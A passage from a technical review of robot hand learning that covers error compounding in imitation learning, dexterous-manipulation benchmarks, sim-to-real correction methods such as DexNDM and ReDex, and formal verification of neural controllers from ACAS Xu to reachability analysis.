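A policy trained on 100 demonstrations from the greedy planner did better than one trained on 5,000 from the tree search, even though the tree search covered slightly more positions. In the tree-search data, the arms were about as likely as not to change their grip in any given part of the motion, so the policy had few consistent examples of the hardest step. Even the policy trained on 100 greedy demonstrations occasionally wavered between clockwise and anticlockwise turns, which slowed it down. *Physics-Driven Data Generation for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization* (2025) also describes inconsistent planner data as a common cause of poor policies, and uses a few human demonstrations to guide its planner.

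The greedy method was too simple for a 16-DoF Allegro hand turning a cube, so Zhu and colleagues built a planner that used a fixed set of grasps and three standard rotations to move between the cube's 24 face-aligned orientations. Any other orientation is at most 63 degrees from one of these, and the policy learned the final adjustment from separate demonstrations. On the real hand, it succeeded in 15 of 24 trials, both for easier targets with a face flat on the palm and for arbitrary ones. The team did not train a hand policy on tree-search data, so the evidence that consistency raises the success rate comes from the arm experiments.

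Human video is presumably at least as inconsistent as the tree search, since it shows many people working in their own ways, yet EgoScale improved with more of it. This may be because, in the final stage, the policy copied at most 100 demonstrations of a single task by trained robot operators, who probably used similar techniques. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of those demonstrations deserves as much attention as the number of hours of human video used before them.

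### How small errors accumulate

Zhu and colleagues' robot hand failed most often when the cube landed in a position that the demonstrations did not include. Most supervised learning relies on test cases resembling the training cases. But a policy's own commands affect what its cameras see next, so one mistake can take it to a state that no demonstration covers.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how bad this can get. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrator encounters, the expected number of mistakes in a task of T steps can be as high as

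εT².

The bound is quadratic, so a task that is ten times as long can have up to a hundred times as many mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the policy never recovers, which spoils that step and all T − t that follow. Adding this up over every possible t gives

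Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) ≤ min(T, εT²).

Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent and the task takes 1,000 steps, about 33 seconds at 30 commands a second. The chance of finishing without a slip is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If the policy never recovers from a slip, an average of about 368 steps are spoiled, compared with about 5 in a 100-step task at the same error rate. If it recovers immediately after every slip, the average is one spoiled step in 1,000. For 90 per cent of the 1,000-step runs to be free of slips, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent per step.

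Real hands fall between these extremes. OpenAI's hand sometimes turned the wrong face of the Rubik's cube and then turned it back, but it could not recover after dropping the cube. Slips are unlikely to be independent, because many happen at the same difficult contact. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, about 65 per cent of the trained policies' trials ran out of time. In most of the time-outs that the software could track, the fingers kept moving during the last two-thirds of the allotted time but made no new progress.

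Many policies, including EgoScale's, now output a sequence of actions at once, which leaves fewer chances to switch between solutions. Zhu and colleagues' hand policy predicted two seconds of motion at a time because shorter sequences looked jerky. But if an object slips early in the sequence, the policy will not react until it computes the next one.

A more direct remedy is to let the policy run, collect the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) shows that repeating this can make the number of mistakes grow only linearly with the length of the task, T. But *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cites a proof that, even when the learner can query the expert, the worst-case loss from having only N demonstrations still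 grows with T²/N.

For a robot hand, the expert may be unable to provide a solution. Zhu and colleagues could not easily use this method because their planner could not find solutions from arbitrary positions. Human video is even less suitable because nobody can ask the people filmed how to correct a robot's failing grasp. An operator can demonstrate recoveries on the robot, but has to know which failures the policy will produce.

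### General policies on hands with many joints

Few teams have tested VLAs on a hand like EgoScale's. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviews 18 papers on policies meant for many tasks. Eight clearly reported tests on a multi-fingered hand, six reported no hand results, and four were unclear. The review compares motor counts for five policies tested on hands. Four used hands with six motors, and one used a hand with twelve. The Gemini Robotics paper pictures a humanoid's hand but gives no result for it. The company Figure claimed that its first Helix model controlled individual fingers but didn't report a success rate.

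Two simulation benchmarks from 2026 provide more evidence. In *DexVerse*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained four policies on 50 demonstrations for each of 19 tasks and ran 50 trials per task. The pretrained VLA π0.5 succeeded in 34 per cent of trials on average, the same as 3D Diffusion Policy, which had no pretraining. A plain diffusion policy reached 32 per cent and OpenVLA, also pretrained, 19 per cent. Yao and colleagues suggest that pretraining on web images and simpler robots helps a policy recognise objects but not control many finger joints. π0.5 lifted a carton with two hands in every trial, but all four policies failed every time they tried to slide out the blade of a utility knife.

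HandsOn has more data, with 18,000 demonstrations totalling about 56 hours. Luo and colleagues trained eight policies, each on all 50 main tasks, and ran 100 trials per task. OpenWAM, a model that also learns to predict future camera images, had the highest success rate, at 29.1 per cent. The average success rate across all eight policies varied widely by skill.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
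| Pushing or flicking without a grasp | 51% |
| Moving a hinge, drawer or lid | 43% |
| Picking up, carrying and releasing | 35% |
| Working a button, trigger or knob | 14% |
| Pouring or filling | 13% |
| Turning an object in or between the hands | 11% |
| Using a held tool on another object | 3% |
| Fitting parts precisely | 2% |

Many failures came after a successful grasp. One task was to move a computer mouse onto its pad and then click it. In 443 of 800 trials, the policy pressed a button before the mouse was in place, which ended the trial. A resting finger and a pressing finger can be in almost the same position, so joint angles and images barely distinguish them. In another task, each hand had to turn a knob to a target angle. Both knobs were within 5 degrees of their targets at once in only 38 of 800 trials, and only 5 trials succeeded. Usually, the first hand to reach its target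 pushed the knob past it while the other hand was still turning. The demonstrations included holding the knob still, but the policies did not reliably learn to stop.

On 16 further tasks without demonstrations, no trained policy succeeded in more than 1 per cent of trials. Luo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra without training it on the benchmark. The model used camera images and measurements of the robot's position to choose palm positions and finger angles. It succeeded in 5.2 per cent of trials on the main tasks and 1.9 per cent on the further 16. A limit on calls to the model ended 39 per cent of its trials, so it might have done somewhat better with more calls.

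These results do not contradict EgoScale's. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their policy for each test task, while the main HandsOn policies learned 50 tasks together. The scores also measure different things. On the 16 new HandsOn tasks, OpenWAM completed 12.9 per cent of the stages on average but only 0.4 per cent of the tasks. Neither benchmark included EgoScale's policy, so these figures don't show whether 20,000 hours of human video would have helped with the knobs or the utility knife.

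### More data or more engineering

In 2025 two roboticists questioned whether scale would be enough. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, objected that the training data lacked touch. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that robots have far less data than language models and that conventional engineering should help close the gap. Zheng and colleagues take the opposite view, describing transfer from people to dexterous robots as "fundamentally a scaling phenomenon".

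Results from EgoScale and an experiment in HandsOn both show that more data helps. In HandsOn, Luo and colleagues trained π0.5 separately on individual tasks. As the number of demonstrations increased from 10 to about 440, success at placing a ball in a bowl rose from 7 to 83 per cent, and success at cutting with scissors rose from 1 to 44 per cent. Both success rates were still rising at the largest number of demonstrations.

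Comparisons between tasks give less reason to expect that more demonstrations will help. Tasks requiring a precise fit had a median of 413 demonstrations each, slightly more than tasks that involved picking up and carrying, but their success rate was about 33 percentage points lower. After adjusting for the number of demonstrations and the length of the task, Luo and colleagues still found a gap of about 25 points. Some skills may therefore need a different kind of data, or far more than a few hundred demonstrations.

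Pei cites evidence that the kind of data matters. In Liber-0, 10,000 hours of glove recordings produced better results than 2 million hours of web video. In another project, DexWild, a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data worked worse than 2:1. Both results suggest that data works better when it closely matches the robot, and engineers have to design equipment to collect such data. Zheng and colleagues also relied on this kind of engineering for their retargeting, matched cameras and aligned recordings.

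Goldberg's argument therefore has considerable support, including from the scaling study itself and from the greedy planner whose 100 demonstrations outperformed 5,000. The evidence for Brooks's objection is less direct. Yao and colleagues attribute failures at fine contact partly to the lack of force feedback but did not test a policy that had it. A direct test would train the same policy with and without touch recordings on a task such as sliding out the knife blade, where the current policies failed in all 200 trials.

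## Carrying a rotation skill from simulation to a real hand

Human video doesn't record contact forces, but a simulator has to compute them to move the object. A policy trained in simulation can therefore practise with forces, although it also learns the simulator's errors. Liu, Wang and Yi (2025), in *DexNDM*, trained a policy in simulation to keep turning objects in the air with a LEAP hand, the 16-motor design that DROP also used. They then recorded how the real hand's joints respond to commands and used the recordings to correct the policy.

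Two other teams worked with the XHand, which has five fingers and 12 motors. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, Dong, He and colleagues (2025) trained the hand at ByteDance Seed to grip with a commanded force. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) had a person push the fingers of the running robot into better positions, then trained a new policy on the resulting data.

### Where the simulator and the hand differ

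Researchers have measured some causes of the sim-to-real gap much better than others.

| Cause | What the teams measured | What they assumed | Error on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Stiffness of the fingertip rubber | Rigid objects with simplified shapes, and friction within a chosen range | Fingers slip, or stick where they should slide |
| Motors and gears or tendons | Joint response to commands, and motor current against fingertip force | Torque that falls in a straight line with speed, and gear play within a chosen range | Fingers stop short or press with the wrong force |
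| Delay | No separate figure | Recent commands and joint angles contain enough information to allow for it | The grip tightens too late |
| Touch sensing | Size and position of the force on each fingertip | Force proportional to how far finger and object overlap, with no sideways part | The policy misjudges which fingers carry the load |
| Vision | Success rates with different ways of locating the object | In one system, that only the object's distance from the palm changes | Fingers close in the wrong place |
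| Wear | No separate figure | Varying the gear play in training covers it | Performance declines over weeks or months |

The traditional remedy is system identification. An engineer moves the real hand, replays the same commands in the simulator, and adjusts the simulator's parameters until the two motions agree. This can correct only the parameters the simulator already has. If it has none for play in the gears, the engineer will end up adjusting another parameter, such as joint friction, to account for the missing motion, and the simulator will then get other movements wrong. Alternatively, the engineer can use a learned actuator model, a network trained on recorded commands and angles to predict a joint's response. This removes the need to choose equations in advance, but the model is reliable only for the kinds of movement and load in the recordings.

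Friction is harder to determine than stiffness because it depends on the object as well as the finger. Dong and colleagues varied friction during training. They also warn that policies exploit unrealistic friction in a simulator, for example by learning a precarious two-finger pinch that fails on the real hand.

Vision errors can matter more than all other sources of error. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) describes seven manipulation tasks that a robot attempted ten times each, using the same finger policy in every trial. The robot succeeded in 11 of 70 trials when the pose-estimation software FoundationPose located the object, and in 67 of 70 with the project's own method of adjusting to the object's position. The final policies in DexNDM and ReDex use no cameras, which avoids vision errors but leaves the policies without a direct measurement of the object's position.

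Wear is the least studied cause, even though OpenAI's block-turning policy had lost most of its score when the team reran it a year later. Sensors change too. Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues reset the XHand's magnetic touch sensors to zero before each run, but the system cannot distinguish any later drift in the readings from a change in force.

Small errors can combine. Suppose two fingertips hold an object while a third turns it, and the sideways load on each holding fingertip rises by 10 N per second. In the simulator, the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the policy always presses 20 per cent harder than the minimum needed to prevent slipping. When the load reaches 2 N, that minimum is 2/0.5 = 4 N, so each holding fingertip presses with 4.8 N.

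If the real motors respond 30 milliseconds late, each fingertip presses with the force that was right 30 milliseconds earlier, when the load was 1.7 N. That force is 1.2 × 1.7/0.5 = 4.08 N, so the grip just holds. If there is no delay but the true friction coefficient is 0.45, the minimum rises to 4.44 N, and 4.8 N is still enough. With both errors at once, the fingertips press with 4.08 N when they need 4.44 N, and the object slips, even though the grip would have passed a test of either error alone. A 30-millisecond delay is short for these systems, since the ReDex policies send a command only every 50 milliseconds.

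### A separate model for each joint

Liu and colleagues first used RL to train five policies, one for each category of object, with information that only a simulator can easily provide, such as the object's exact position. They then used behaviour cloning to train a single policy on the successful runs. Its inputs are the last ten joint angles and commands, the orientation of the wrist, and the axis to turn the object about. It receives no touch data, so it can detect load on a finger only from the joints, which lag further behind their commands when something resists them.

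To correct this policy, Liu and colleagues needed a model that predicts where the real joints will go after a command. They trained a separate model for each joint, using only that joint's angle and command over the last ten steps, or 20 numbers. The more obvious input, the same history for all 16 joints, would have been 320 numbers.

A joint's motion does depend on the rest of the hand and on the object. But these affect the joint only by making it easier or harder to move. For joint i, the team writes

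H q̈_i + G = τ_i,

where τ_i is the motor's torque, q̈_i is the joint's angular acceleration, H is its effective inertia and G is the torque that resists it. A heavier object, a moving neighbour or a fingertip pressed against a surface all change H and G. The joint's recent response to commands reflects both, so a network can estimate their effect without knowing where the object is.

Modeling each joint separately takes less data because there are far fewer situations to cover. Suppose each joint's recent motion falls into one of ten typical patterns. Sixteen separate models need examples of 160 patterns in total, and every recording of the moving hand adds data for all 16. The whole hand has 10^16 possible combinations of these patterns. A whole-hand model doesn't need an example of each one, but with limited data it can learn coincidences, such as the thumb happening to bend whenever the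 index finger was under load.

The team also offers a proof. Let P be the distribution of hand motions during the real task, Q the distribution in the recordings, and g the operation of keeping only one joint's history and its next angle. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and discarding information can never increase it:

KL(g(P) ‖ g(Q)) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q).

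The recordings therefore match the task at least as closely for a single joint's motion as for the whole hand's. The team uses this to derive a tighter limit on how much a model's error can differ between the recordings and the task. This does not guarantee a smaller error, because one joint's history might contain too little information to predict its next angle.

The experiments suggest that a joint's history usually contains enough information to predict its motion. When the team trained both kinds of model on 3.1 million simulated trajectories and tested them on similar ones, the separate joint models were almost as accurate as the whole-hand model. When trained on 7,500 real trajectories, they were more accurate than the whole-hand model, and much more accurate on motions unlike those in the recordings. A joint's history cannot show an upcoming contact, because just before a fingertip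 touches a cube, its joint moves as it would in empty air. Liu and colleagues call this kind of partial information the main limit of their method and suggest adding touch sensing.

### The box of soft balls

The models need recordings of joints under load. The direct way to get them is to run the policy on real objects, but the hand keeps dropping the objects and a person has to put them back. This took the team about 43 seconds per trajectory, or about 200 seconds if cameras also tracked the object.

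The team put the hand in a container of soft balls, which it calls the Chaos Box, and replayed commands from the simulated policy. The balls press on the fingers with constantly changing forces, the hand has nothing to drop, and nobody has to reset it. The team also added small random changes to the commands about half the time so the recordings covered a wider range of motion.

Liu and colleagues estimate that matching the results of 4,000 such trajectories would take 7.5 million trajectories of actual rotation, or 417,000 hours at 200 seconds each. They got this figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond their data, and they call it approximate. The evidence that the training data must include some load is clearer. They adapted UAN and ASAP, two correction methods developed for robots with legs and arms, and trained them on recordings of the hand moving freely. The resulting policies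 could not turn even a simple cylinder. Neither method was meant for a hand holding objects, so this is weak evidence against the methods, but training on free movement evidently did not prepare the policies for the forces of a held object.

### Correcting the commands

The joint models do not control the hand. They are used to train a second network, the residual policy, which adds a correction to each command. In simulation, a command a_t moved the joints to the angles q_(t+1). The joint models, written together as f, predict where the same command would have moved the real joints. Leaving out the history for simplicity, the residual policy learns the correction r_t that minimises

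‖q_(t+1) − f(a_t + r_t)‖.

On the robot, the joints receive a_t + r_t. If a command moves a simulated joint by 3 degrees but the model predicts only 2 degrees for the real one, the residual policy learns to increase the command, while the original policy stays unchanged.

This makes the real joints move as the simulated ones did, on the assumption that the object will then also move as it did in simulation. The formula has no term for the object. If a real cube is more slippery than the simulated one, the fingers can reproduce the simulated motion and still slide on the cube.

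### Results by object and wrist pose

The team measured how far the hand turned each object before losing it. The table gives the results in full turns, converted from radians. The rows for the three groups of objects are averages over rotation about several axes with the palm facing down. The rows for wrist poses cover only rotation about the z-axis.

| Condition | No correction | Correction from whole-hand model | Correction from joint models |
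|---|---|---|---|
| Regular objects | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Small objects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Irregular objects | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Palm up | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Palm down | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Base of hand up | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Base of hand down | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Thumb up | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Thumb down | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The whole-hand correction was worse than no correction in every row, presumably because it disturbed commands that would have worked. The joint models helped in every row, increasing rotation by about 60 per cent for regular and irregular objects but by only 18 per cent for small ones, where some of the differences are within the variation between repeated tests. With the palm facing down, the hand could also rotate objects 10 to 16 cm long roughly one full turn about their long axis, which the team believes no earlier system had done.

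Liu and colleagues also compare their results with those published for AnyRotate, an earlier system with specialised touch sensors and a different hand. In a test across rotation axes, AnyRotate turned a cube about 1.0 times, the uncorrected LEAP policy 2.4 times and the corrected one 6.2 times. For two of the other three objects, a container and a gum box, the uncorrected policy already had most of the corrected policy's lead over AnyRotate, so that part of the lead must come from the original policy or the choice of hand.

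### Gripping with a commanded force

DexNDM's policy turns an object without instructions about how hard to press. Enforcing a limit such as 5 N per fingertip requires a hand that can measure and regulate force. The XHand has 120 touch sensors on each fingertip but no joint torque sensors. It reports motor current instead, so Dong and colleagues calibrated the current.

They applied a range of forces to each fingertip and recorded the motor current I and the fingertip force F. They did the same in simulation, where the torque τ is known. Both relationships were close to straight lines:

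F_real ≈ α I and F_sim ≈ β τ.

The team then divided the current and the torque each by its largest value, so that both ran from 0 to 1. During training the policy received the scaled torque, and on the robot it received the scaled current instead.

This calibration matches force as a fraction of the fingertip's maximum, so the same reading can mean different forces on the robot and in simulation. If the real fingertip can press with at most 10 N and the simulated one with 12 N, a reading of 0.5 means 5 N on the robot and 6 N in simulation. The team also calibrated the joints while they were almost still. When a joint moves, some of the current goes into overcoming friction in the gears, so the same reading can mean less force at the fingertip.

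The simulated motors also had imperfections. A motor produced no torque until the joint was a certain distance from its target, which imitates play in the gears. The maximum torque fell with speed according to

τ_max = τ_0 (1 − |q̇|/q̇_max),

where τ_0 is the torque at standstill, q̇ is the joint's speed and q̇_max is its top speed. At half its top speed, a joint could therefore use only half of τ_0. The program drew new values for every motor at the start of each simulated attempt. To discourage fragile pinches, the team trained the grasping policy to catch objects that fell into an open palm.

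Grip strength rose roughly linearly with the commanded force. The paper does not report how far the actual force was from the command, which an engineer would need to know to write a specification. Contact forces ranged from 44.5 to 93.9 (the paper does not state the unit), with the gentlest grip almost half as strong as the firmest.

In a second task, the hand turned a cube about one axis in steps of 90 degrees. Over ten real trials, the policy averaged 25.1 steps in a row, with scores from 8 to 55. Without touch information, it averaged 1.1. Research on learning from video still lacks this kind of direct comparison. The result supports Brooks's argument about touch, but DexNDM's policy turned a cube several times without touch. That policy received ten steps of joint history, while the XHand policy received only its latest joint angles and last command. Both policies may just need some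 evidence of load, which can come from touch or from how the joints respond.

The result also depended on how the program represented the cube's orientation, which a sensor inside the cube measured. The best policy used six numbers that change smoothly as the cube turns. With quaternions, a common format in which two different sets of four numbers describe the same orientation, the average fell from 25.1 steps to 2.9.

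A second paper with the same title, *Closing the Reality Gap*, appeared in 2026 (Zhao, Li and colleagues). It lists affiliations with Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and University College London, but Zhe Zhao and Zhibin Li also contributed to the ByteDance paper. The abstracts are almost identical, and the hand, the two tasks and the calibration method are the same. The 2026 paper is shorter and seems to be a reworked version of the first, so it should not count as an independent replication. It gives some numbers that appear only as symbols in the first paper. For example, the cube counted as reaching a target when it was within 0.3 radian, or about 17 degrees.

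### Repairing a policy one finger at a time

Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues noticed that their transferred policies often coordinated the fingers well but put one finger in the wrong place or released it at the wrong moment. In ReDex, an operator watches the robot and selects the faulty finger on a keyboard. The controller then softens that finger so the operator can push it while the policy continues to drive the others.

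The corrected joint angles alone, like fingertip positions tracked from video, would not record how hard the finger should press. The team therefore used the measured fingertip forces f to compute new targets beneath the object's surface:

a = q + K⁻¹ Jᵀ f.

Here q denotes the measured joint angles, Jᵀ converts fingertip forces into joint torques, and K is a chosen stiffness that converts the torques into extra joint movement. The team combined these targets with the original policy's commands for the other fingers and smoothed the joins. It then trained a new policy by behaviour cloning, with the fingertip forces as an additional input.

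One task was to flip a box or a mobile phone by 90 degrees within the hand. The original policy succeeded in 7 of 50 trials, and the repaired policies succeeded in 43 of 50. The other task was to rotate a screwdriver through a full turn. Average progress, measured in quarter-turns, rose from 26 to 95.3 per cent across three screwdrivers. In a smaller test with the box, a policy trained on the corrected motion alone succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, compared with 9 of 10 for the complete method.

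For the box, the repairs took little human time. Thirty successful recordings contained 2.4 minutes of guidance, compared with 13.2 minutes when a person guided the hand throughout, although neither figure includes failed attempts or resets. For the small screwdriver, the human input was closer to a demonstration than to an occasional repair, because the operator was guiding at least one finger for 84 per cent of the recorded time.

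The team also tried two methods that, like DexNDM, add a learned correction to the original commands. In 25 trials each with the box, one succeeded 3 times and the other once, compared with 4 times for the original policy. The team trained these corrections on only 30 recordings, while Liu and colleagues used thousands, which may explain the difference. ReDex itself needed a separate policy for each object. Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues suspect that the new policies are more sensitive to unfamiliar conditions than the original. Each repair also creates a new policy, so tests of the original policy no longer apply.

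### Ten thousand trials with grippers

Tests of transfer to robotic hands usually involve at most a few dozen trials per condition. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 real trials, but on two-armed robots with simple grippers. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, an existing vision-language-action model, on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, with no real data. They then varied the background, lighting, objects and clutter in the real tests.

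Domain randomisation helped most when it changed the geometry of the scene. Without randomisation, real-world success averaged 7 per cent. Raising or lowering the simulated table by up to 3 cm increased the average to 27 per cent, and shifting the camera by up to 1 cm increased it to 21 per cent. Varying only the background gave 15 per cent, and varying only the lighting gave 13 per cent. All the variations together gave 38 per cent. In a separate set of experiments with a modified policy, RL in simulation raised real-world success from 5.6 to 33.4 per cent, and to 42.8 per cent when combined with randomisation.

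In another test, the team distorted the simulator's physics, cutting the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity to about a two-hundredth of its normal value. Correct physics gave better results on the real robot, but it mattered less than realistic images. This finding probably does not carry over to hands. A gripper that closes on a bottle mostly needs to be in the right place, whereas turning an object within the hand depends on which fingertips stick and which slide.

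### What success in simulation predicts

Jin and colleagues tested each policy in simulation under conditions absent from its training, so the simulated and real results can be compared. These are the success rates for the policies trained with every kind of variation.

| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two bowls | 65% | 63% |
| Press a bell | 54% | 50% |
| Pick up two bottles | 52% | 24% |
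| Hit a block with a hammer | 49% | 12% |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 44% | 41% |

The bell and hammer tasks had about the same score in simulation, but on the real robot the bell task succeeded more than four times as often. The simulated score was higher than the real one for all 50 pairings of task and training method. Within each task, though, the methods that did better in simulation also tended to do better on the robot. (The appendix gives identical real counts for the bell and the bottles under three of the methods, apparently by mistake, but the pattern also holds without them.) Simulation could therefore help engineers choose between training methods for these tasks, but only real trials could establish the success rate.

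Simulated tests can even rank methods in the wrong order, as they did with the two versions of DROP's planner until the researchers added errors to the simulator. Such tests are therefore more useful if they include the kinds of error the robot will face. Testing in a second simulator is one way to introduce such errors. When Liu and colleagues moved their policy from Isaac Gym to two other simulators, a correction trained on data from the new simulator increased the rotation score by about half in each. Simulators of the same hand evidently differ enough to affect a policy.

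Training on a wider range of conditions makes a policy tolerate more of these errors, but the real hand may still fall outside that range. Dong and colleagues compared simulated and real contacts during a rotation task and found that the real measurements fell within the simulated range. This is useful evidence for that task and hand, but it does not cover a worn gear or an effect the simulator leaves out, such as the sideways force on the touch sensors.

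A policy can also fail inside the range. If ξ stands for one set of conditions, such as a particular friction and delay, RL looks for the policy π with the highest average reward,

max_π E_ξ[R(π, ξ)],

while a guarantee would need a bound on the worst case, min_ξ R(π, ξ). Suppose training varies the friction coefficient evenly between 0.3 and 1.0, and the policy always succeeds above 0.335 and always drops the object below it. Its success rate in simulation is 95 per cent. On a wet glass with a coefficient of 0.32, which is within the training range, it fails every time.

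## Proofs about neural controllers, from aircraft to hands

To rule out a failure like the one with the wet glass, an engineer needs a proof that covers every condition in a stated range. An influential early example comes from aviation.

ACAS Xu issues turn instructions to unmanned aircraft so that they avoid collisions. Its developers stored the instructions in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system selects the instruction with the lowest score.

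Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail on an input between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described a program that searches for an input that violates a stated property and can also prove that none exists. They used it to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
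|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar encounters: "clear" is never the worst-scored instruction | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 8 and 3 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
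| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The other three properties concerned one network each, and Reluplex proved all of them in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

The violations had different causes. After a "weak left", one network's output did not match the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. But the team decided that the 35 networks that sometimes scored "clear" worst behaved acceptably. These networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous instruction, even when the intruder is far away. In those cases the property was wrong, although it took only one sentence to state and concerned only five inputs.

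### Every input in a set

A verification problem of this kind consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property to prove is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

For example, X can contain every encounter in which the intruder approaches from the left within given ranges of distance, angle and speed, and Y every output in which "strong right" has the lowest score. X has infinitely many members, so testing cannot check them all.

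The hidden layers of each aircraft network contain 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU is active if its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. A network with only two of these units already shows why proofs are difficult. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

with x between 0 and 1, and suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6.

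The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each part of the formula. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the method bounds y between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This interval includes values above 0.6, so the method cannot prove the requirement. The interval is too wide because the method treats the two terms separately, although both use the same x. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second.

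Splitting the range of x at 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is inactive and y = x. Above 0.5, both units are active and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So y stays within [0, 0.5], and the requirement holds. The split works because the formula is linear on each side, so the x terms can cancel. Interval arithmetic alone would still give [0, 1] for the upper half.

Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n linear pieces. For n = 300 that is about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, Reluplex avoided most of the case splits, because fixing about 10 per cent of the units as active or inactive often produced bounds that settled all the others.

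The time a check takes still depends heavily on the size of the input region X. In one test, the team checked that the chosen instruction stayed the same when the inputs varied around a given point. The check took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when each could vary by 0.1.

Newer tools reduce the need for splitting by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies below the line 0.5x and above the line x − 0.5 throughout the range. Since ReLU(x) is x here, y is at least x − 0.5x, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This gives the exact range without a split. The choice of lines matters, because using zero as the lower line would have given an upper bound of 1. In a large network some error usually remains, and the tool has to split the worst cases.

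The tool α,β-CROWN works this way on a graphics processor and won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and 11 teams and 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The benchmarks still include the aircraft networks, alongside much larger image classifiers. α,β-CROWN also accepts recurrent networks and transformers, which many hand policies use.

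The properties proved about image classifiers are often very narrow. A typical problem is to prove that the network's answer for one picture stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. The proof covers only that picture and its near copies, so each new picture needs a new proof.

Computers also round numbers, which can introduce errors into a proof. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding kept them from fully guaranteeing Reluplex's results. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. Rounding is a minor problem for a hand, because an engineer can add a small margin to every limit, and errors in the friction model are far larger.

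### Following the controller through time

A proof that a network outputs "strong right" does not show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond and what the network outputs at each later step until they have passed. Katz and colleagues left this question for later work, and it also arises for hand policies.

Closed-loop verification analyses the controller and the physics together. If x_t is the state at step t, π the controller and F the physics, then

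x_(t+1) = F(x_t, π(x_t)).

The tool starts with a set R_0 of possible starting states and computes a set R_1 that contains every state the system could reach in one step. From R_1 it computes R_2, and so on. Each R_t is called a reachable set, and the whole sequence is called a reachable tube. If no set in the tube contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all the steps the tube covers.

Exact reachable sets usually have complicated shapes, so tools replace them with larger, simpler sets, such as boxes. The proof stays valid because the larger set still contains every reachable state, but the excess can grow at each step. Suppose a controller halves a joint's error x at each step by applying a correction u = −0.5x, so the new error is x + u. If the error starts within 1 degree of zero, it is below 0.001 degrees after ten steps. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, so it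 adds [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], which is 1.5 times as wide as the starting interval. After ten steps, its bound on the error is about 58 degrees.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reduces this growth by tracking a linear approximation of how each command depends on the state. The largest test had six drones linked by spring-like forces, with 72 numbers in the state. The tool computed reachable sets for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in about 0.2 seconds. In position, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by simulating 100,000 random cases, a method that can only underestimate the true width.

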